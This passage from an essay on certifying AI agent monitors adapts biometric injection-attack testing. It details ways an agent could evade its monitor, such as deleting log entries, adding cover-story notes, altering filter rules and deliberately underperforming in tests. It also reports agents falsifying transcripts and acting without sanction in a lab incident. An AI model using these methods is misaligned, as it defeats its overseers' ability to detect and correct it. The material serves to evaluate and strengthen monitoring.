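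Assuming an intact record is a sound way to study a judge, but the resulting 81.5% holds for a monitor in use only as long as nobody alters the record. Zhang and colleagues cite the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason to monitor agents. In that attack, METR found agents falsifying new transcript entries, which append-only storage would not have stopped.

An ordinary security test could miss this too. Such tests often start with an outsider trying to break in, whereas the agent is already inside, with permissions the company gave it. The security team may also not think to test filters and summaries.

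Zhang and colleagues' results show why those stages matter even when nobody tampers. To save money, they used a set of rules to select which actions the judge would review. This cut the average number of reviews per run from 8.15 to 2.33. False alarms fell by half, but detection also fell, from 81.5% to 72.8%. In five of the ten unsafe runs that only the full review had caught, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the unsafe behaviour. Two of those actions were clicks in a browser, which the log identified only by number, so the rules had no information about what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the judge reviewed the relevant actions but was too lenient. A developer who saw only the 72.8% wouldn't know that they needed better rules or fuller records to address half of these misses, and a better judge or a stricter threshold to address the other half.

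A company can still leave the pipeline to its security team, but that team has to treat the monitored model as the attacker, test every stage up to the judge, and report its result next to the judge's miss rate. A company that does this is modelling the two classes separately, with a different team responsible for each.

### One unrestricted test

An evaluator could also drop the two classes and let an attacker try any method against the whole monitor. The billing company cares whether its customer records get out, not which component failed. Two separate tests could miss attacks that fit neither class, such as stopping the judge, changing its verdict or acting through a channel that nobody records. A single test also avoids arguments about whether weakening a test file, for example, counts as tampering.

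These are good reasons to run an unrestricted test, but it shouldn't be the only one. An attacker who has found an easy route has little reason to try another. If the judge in the example missed 30% of attacks, a well-informed attacker would never tamper, and 100 attempts would produce about 30 successes, all judgment attacks. Suppose the developer then improved the judge until it missed only 5%. In the next test, the attacker would succeed 19.6% of the time, always by exploiting a weakness in the pipeline that the first test never exercised.

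An unrestricted test can also show that something is wrong without showing where. Laws and colleagues describe this problem in a check that users can run on the service from outside. A user registers two agents, forbids them to contact each other and sees whether the service enforces the ban. If it doesn't, the user may be unable to tell whether the fault is in the software that makes the decisions or in the database behind it. Only someone who can see the traffic between the software and the database can tell.

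How well outside checks work also depends on how often the attacker misbehaves. If a compromised service cheats on 1% of requests, and a check always detects cheating on the request it tests, a round of four checks has a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of exposing the service. Exposing it would take about 25 rounds on average. Even this assumes that the service can't tell a check from an ordinary request, and an AI model that recognises a test would break the same assumption.

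Biometric laboratories can test the attack detector alone as well as the full system, so that a strict comparator doesn't hide a weak detector.

An evaluator of AI monitors can partly combine the approaches. If the evaluator has a protected copy of each record from the recording point, and the attacker didn't control that point, the evaluator can sort the successful attacks from an unrestricted test into judgment attacks, pipeline attacks and neither. But sorting only covers attacks that someone tried, so the evaluator still has to assign some attackers to each route.

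### Combined attacks and cost

A valid objection to separate tests is that they can miss attacks that use both routes. Suppose the billing agent deletes the copying command and also writes a note saying that the logging service had restarted. The company's checks detect 80% of tampering. If the note persuades the reviewer to ignore half of those warnings, no one acts on the tampering in 20% + 40% = 60% of attempts, and the attack succeeds in 0.60 × 0.98 = 58.8% of attempts. Separate tests would give success rates of 5% for deception and 19.6% for tampering. Nobody could calculate the 58.8% from those two figures, because neither test measures how a reviewer reacts to a gap in the log that comes with an explanation.

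An evaluator of AI monitors could pair tampering methods with cover stories, just as ISO/IEC's draft pairs injection methods with kinds of false face. Three tampering methods and four cover stories would make 12 combinations, a manageable number, but the list would cover only combinations the evaluator had thought of.

The objection about cost is weaker, because judgment attacks don't need a live system. Zhang and colleagues tested their judge mainly on runs that other researchers had already published. Suppose judging a saved run costs $1 and staging a live attack costs $50. Then 300 judgment attacks on saved runs, 100 live pipeline attacks and 50 live combined attacks would cost $7,800 in total, while an unrestricted test with 450 live attacks would cost $22,500. The saving would be smaller if the evaluator wanted attackers that adapt to the judge, because a saved run can't change in response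 to a verdict.

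## What carries over from biometric certification to AI monitoring

Evaluators who test judgment attacks and pipeline attacks separately don't have to invent the whole procedure. Biometric certification already has documents, limits and laboratories for a similar pair of attacks. Most of its parts also suit AI monitors, though usually with changes:

| Part of biometric certification | Does it transfer? |
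|---|---|
| Security target | Yes |
| Separating the route from the content | Yes, for pipeline attacks |
| Reporting the worst species | Yes |
| List of attack species | With changes: the test runs have to stay private |
| Cap on false alarms | With changes: the biometric limit is far too high |
| Attack rating | No: it mostly counts human time and skill |
| Assurance levels | With changes: they need a new basis |
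| Independent laboratory | With changes: the attacker may be more capable than the laboratory |
| Retesting | With changes: it has to happen much more often |

### Parts that need little change

A security target suits an AI monitor as well as it suits a biometric product. The ISO/IEC draft on injection attacks requires a security target to describe the product's dependencies. This would be very useful for a monitor, because the developer would have to name any model that writes summaries and any log that belongs to another system. The draft also requires a security target to cover all existing threats. That is harder for AI agents, whose behaviour can surprise even their testers, so a monitor's security target should list the threats considered without claiming to be complete.

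In a pipeline attack, the route is the place where the record changes, and the content is what the judge reads instead of the original. Separating the two works well for these attacks. A judgment attack leaves the record unchanged and so has no route, which means evaluators have to group judgment attacks by what misleads the judge.

Reporting results for the worst attack species may matter even more for agents than for masks, because agents can share what they learn. During the July incident at AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

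### Private test runs and affordable alarms

A published set of attack runs can end up in the training data of the next judge, which would then do well on those runs without getting better at catching others. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, counts keeping test data out of training among the signs of a sound evaluation. Evaluators could publish the list of attack species, keep the runs private and add new species in each round.

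A false-alarm cap prevents a developer from passing by flagging everything, but the draft's recommended maximum of 15% is too high to be useful for a monitor. In a million harmless runs, it would allow 150,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. Biometric systems can tolerate a higher rate because a wrongly rejected customer can try again, whereas every false alarm from a monitor takes up a reviewer's time.

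The cap should therefore depend on how many alarms the reviewers can handle:

highest affordable false-alarm rate = false alarms that reviewers can handle / harmless runs

If a company has 20,000 harmless runs a month and time to review 200 false alarms, its monitor can flag at most 1% of those runs. Warnings about gaps in the log count towards the 200 if the same people handle them.

### Rating an attacker that works fast

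The rating system is the clearest failure. Most of its points usually come from working days and expertise, which an AI attacker may have cheaply. The expert attack from the injection section scored 20 points. Here is the same attack with time and skill set to zero:

| Factor | Human attacker | AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Time to discover and repeat | 9 | 0 |
| Skill to discover and repeat | 9 | 0 |
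| Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 2 |

The attack falls from "Enhanced Basic" to "no rating", the label for the easiest attacks. A product could pass at the Substantial level despite the 41-point attack, but that attack falls to 12 points, and the product would now fail.

Zero is an extreme assumption, since the draft gives zero points for time only when a phase takes less than an hour. If the model already had the skill but needed as many days as a human expert, the first attack would score 11. But hundreds of copies working in parallel could shorten that time considerably.

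A different scale of points wouldn't solve the problem, because too few factors remain. An attack on a monitor doesn't need a victim's face, and a software attack may need only standard equipment. If time and skill also score zero, the attack can earn at most 24 points: 11 for knowledge of the product, 8 for access to it and 5 for human scrutiny. At the Substantial level, an attack must score 40 before it no longer counts against the product.

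The "not practical" mark is also risky to carry over. The draft describes it as the limit of what an evaluation laboratory can do, but a model may be well able to do what a laboratory can't. A laboratory can also give this mark when a guard watches so closely that an attacker wouldn't dare to try. That makes sense for people, who risk arrest, but an agent may have much less to lose.

A better rating would use things that stay scarce for an AI attacker:

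- permissions beyond those the agent already has
- information about the monitor that the agent can't look up
- the number of failed attempts before an alarm stops it
- the cost of the computing power it needs

Evaluators can measure all of these, but the last will probably fall quickly, so they need to date each rating. The ISO/IEC draft also notes that an attack's level can change over time.

The assurance levels then need a new basis too. Their names come from the EU Cybersecurity Act, which ties the level to the risk of a product's intended use. That principle carries over well to AI monitoring, since an agent with access to customer records needs a better monitor than an agent that formats documents. But each level should specify what the attacker knows and can access. The lowest level might assume an agent that knows nothing about the monitor, and the highest an agent that knows the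 monitor's full design, controls its own machine and cooperates with other agents.

### When the attacker is better than the laboratory

When the attacker is an AI model, evaluators may lack two advantages of a biometric laboratory, which can make the masks it needs and can normally count on the person wearing one to try to get in.

AISI's incident shows that even a specialised government institute can be surprised, so a laboratory's failure to find a weakness is limited evidence that a stronger model would also fail to find one. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI found it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring rather than a monitor built to watch the evaluation. AISI then contained it within about an hour. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

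Laboratories can partly compensate by giving their testers advantages that the agent lacks, such as the monitor's source code or extra permissions. They can also use a capable model as the test attacker, but then it may hold back. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model that notices an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The evaluator then measures:

observed success rate = true success rate × share of attempts in which the model really tries

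Suppose a model fails in all 300 independent attempts. If it really tried every time, its true success rate is probably below 1%. If it really tried only one time in ten, its success rate when trying could be as high as 10%.

Evaluators can check for this by planting known weaknesses in a test copy of the monitor. If a model misses weaknesses that human testers easily find, it is either unable or unwilling to attack well, so its failures are weak evidence that the monitor is secure. The check isn't conclusive, because a model could exploit the planted weaknesses and ignore the real ones. Using human testers and models from several developers would reduce this risk.

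### Certificates that go out of date within weeks

When a biometric product is updated, a laboratory can test the new version with the same masks. In AI monitoring, the attacker is the watched model, which also changes. A new version may explain itself differently or write down less of its reasoning, so attack runs saved from the old version may be too easy a test for the monitor.

Models and monitors can change monthly. Repeating a 25-day Substantial test every month would take 300 person-days a year, more than one full-time tester could manage. A cheaper approach is to repeat only the tests that a change affects:

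| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New judge or alarm threshold | Judgment tests on saved runs |
| New version of the watched model | Both classes, with new attack runs |
| New tool or permission for the agent | Pipeline tests and a check for unrecorded routes |
| New storage, filter or summariser | Pipeline tests, and judgment tests if the judge normally receives different text |

The EU code uses similar triggers for the safety reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office. Samwald and colleagues list new tools, further training and more computing power at the time of use among the possible reasons for an update. A developer that deliberately makes a change that warrants an update has to finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The code also calls for updates on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. For a monitor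 that changes monthly, the triggers are much more useful than the six-month limit.

### Combining rates with yes-or-no findings

Biometrics experts had to reconcile two ways of testing when they began work on injection attacks. ISO formed a joint group from its information security and biometrics committees. Andrew Hughes, a group member who works for the face verification company FaceTec, says in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* that biometrics experts want statistics from large evaluations, while security experts ask, "did I get in or not?"

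The group's first draft uses both a rate for rejected genuine users and a pass or fail for attacks. AI monitors also need the judge's miss rate for each attack species, because a judge often catches one attack and misses a similar one. The evaluator shouldn't average these results. A monitor should pass only if the judge's error rates are below their limits and the testers have found no reproducible way to alter the record unnoticed.

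The draft also defines useful terms for findings that aren't rates. A "vulnerability" makes an attack possible, while a "technical fact" is a slight weakness or bad practice that doesn't make one possible. A "non-compliance" is a departure from the security target, and according to the draft it doesn't call the product's security into question. That rule is too lenient for a monitor. If the security target specifies a published fingerprint every 100 seconds and the recorder takes ten minutes, recent entries remain unprotected for six times as long.

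Combining the two approaches may take time. Hughes expected a stable draft by January 2026, but the document was still a working draft in June.

### A test plan for the billing agent

The following plan is an illustration built from the biometric documents, mainly the ISO/IEC draft. It isn't an existing standard, and its results are fictional. The security target could read:

> The monitor watches a coding agent that maintains billing software, and protects the customer records and the log of the agent's work. The attacker is the agent, which has its normal permissions and knows how the monitor works. The recording point is a program on a separate machine that saves each command before running it, along with the agent's written reasoning. A filter removes routine file listings, and a language model judges the rest. The judge may miss at most 15% of any species of judgment attack and flag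 at most 1% of harmless runs. Append-only storage and published fingerprints protect saved entries, and an alarm sounds if entries stop arriving. The agent's test program has no network access. The evaluation does not cover the judge's training data or dishonest staff.

In the judge-only test, the evaluator gives the judge intact records of attacks from four species: harm that looks like ordinary work, false explanations, text addressed to the judge, and runs with little written reasoning. Each species has 150 runs, each from a different task, because 15 versions of each of ten tasks would provide much less evidence. The judge also reads 3,000 harmless runs.

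**Grid of altered records.** The evaluator uses its own access to change the record at each stage:

| Where the record changes | Entry missing | Harmless entry in its place | Gap with an innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording point | Test | Test | Test |
| Storage | Test | Test | Test |
| Filter | Test | Not possible | Test |
| Transmission | Test | Test | Test |

This gives 11 combinations, close to the ISO/IEC draft's minimum of ten attack types. The evaluator tries each combination 30 times, making 330 changes in total, and counts how many neither the tamper checks nor the judge detects. If the monitor catches all 30 changes in one combination, its miss rate for that combination is probably below 10%.

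The grid doesn't show whether the agent could make these changes itself. The evaluator should complete the grid even if nobody finds a way for the agent to make them, because a newer model may soon find one.

Human testers spend ten person-days looking for ways to alter the record from the agent's position, and a model does the same with a fixed computing budget. Both work on an isolated copy with fake customer records and ten planted weaknesses. Following AISI's lessons from July, a separate monitor watches the search in real time and can block actions outside its scope. The testers repeat any successful method 20 times.

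In the full-system test, the evaluator stages 100 live attempts, with reviewers who don't know which runs are tests. The attacker has to deceive the judge in 30 attempts, has to alter the record in another 30, and can choose either method in the remaining 40. An attempt succeeds if the fake records leave the system and nobody acts within an hour. The evaluator uses a protected copy of the log to sort the successes by cause.

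The report needs at least these lines:

| Line | Fictional entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Watched model, judge, recorder and filter, with dates |
| Attacker | Normal permissions, full knowledge of the monitor's design |
| Judge's worst species | False explanations: 12 of 150 missed (8%, plausible range 4% to 14%) |
| False alarms | 15 of 3,000 harmless runs (0.5%) |
| Worst altered record | Entry missing at the filter: 30 of 30 unnoticed |
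| Ways to alter the record | One: the agent can change the filter's rules (20 of 20 attempts) |
| Full system | 34 of 100 attempts succeeded: 3 by deception, 31 by tampering |
| Test attacker's ability | The model found 7 of 10 planted weaknesses |
| Unrecorded routes | None known |
| Withheld information | Details of the filter weakness, until the developer fixes it |
| Valid until | Any change to the model, its tools, its permissions or the monitor |

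This monitor fails even though its judge meets both limits. The fingerprints protect the stored log but not the version the filter passes on. The developer can move the filter's rules out of the agent's reach. The evaluator then repeats the search, the 60 attempts on the filter and the full-system test. The judge-only results remain valid if the filter still passes on the same text in normal use.

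The result for planted weaknesses does not justify relying heavily on the search. Only ten weaknesses were planted, so the model's true rate of finding such weaknesses could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and real ones may be harder to find.

### Who could run the tests

Government institutes have some of the access they would need. AISI can test models with the developers' misuse filters switched off, which makes it easier to build a capable test attacker. After the July incident, it began introducing tighter network controls and real-time monitoring of its evaluations. It also planned an outside review by METR, which is sensible for an institute that may have to judge other organisations' monitors.

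METR is itself a candidate. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in how tests go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they assess.

SE Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for this role. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Biometrics has similar overlaps. For example, the editor of its injection specification also runs a testing laboratory. The objection about authority is harder to answer because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

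Independent access also doesn't guarantee a full public report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research and not monitoring, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. A report on a monitor could work the same way, provided it stated how many vulnerabilities it left out and the class of each.

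In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) makes testing and auditing one of five principles for AI legislation. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or organisations they license would carry out mandatory tests, and that the government could stop a developer from releasing a model or using it internally. The tests would cover loss of control, among other risks, so tests of monitors would fit well. Licensing would also bring AI evaluation closer to biometrics, where some certification schemes rely on accredited laboratories.

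The proposal isn't law, and its prospects are uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one professor of public affairs told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any such regulation. For now, a US developer can largely choose whether to let outsiders test its monitor.

Biometric laboratories could help with the evaluation method because they know how to write security targets and document attacks. Biometric Update reports that iBeta works with a cybersecurity partner on its injection tests. The laboratories would still need people who understand language models, since experience with masks and virtual cameras is little help in judging an agent's reasoning.

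### What the EU's code asks for

The EU code covers both monitoring and the preservation of evidence. Under it, developers should keep gathering information about their models after release, for example by logging inputs and outputs with techniques that show where data came from, and by monitoring reasoning that outsiders can't see. They also have to give independent evaluators access to their most capable released models, to any written reasoning, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, which would be especially useful for building a test attacker.

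Several of the code's provisions apply directly to pipeline attacks. According to the code, evidence of a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of it, so developers should document relevant information beforehand. They must keep incident documentation for at least five years. The code lists AI models among possible insider threats, and under it developers should leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts safeguards. It gives defences against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards as an example of an emerging safety measure.

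These provisions give a developer good reasons to test both classes. But keeping a log for five years doesn't prove that it was accurate to begin with, and a developer can't tell from a general safety margin whether to repair the judge or the pipeline. Reporting a separate result for each class would make the required documentation much more informative.

The code also protects evaluators in ways that would suit tests of monitors. Developers may not train their models on an evaluator's test runs without permission. If the evaluator follows the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, the developer can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

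However, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in ways other than following the code. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against them since 2 August 2026. The Commission says that the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The billing company only uses such a model, so the chapter wouldn't require it to test its own monitor.
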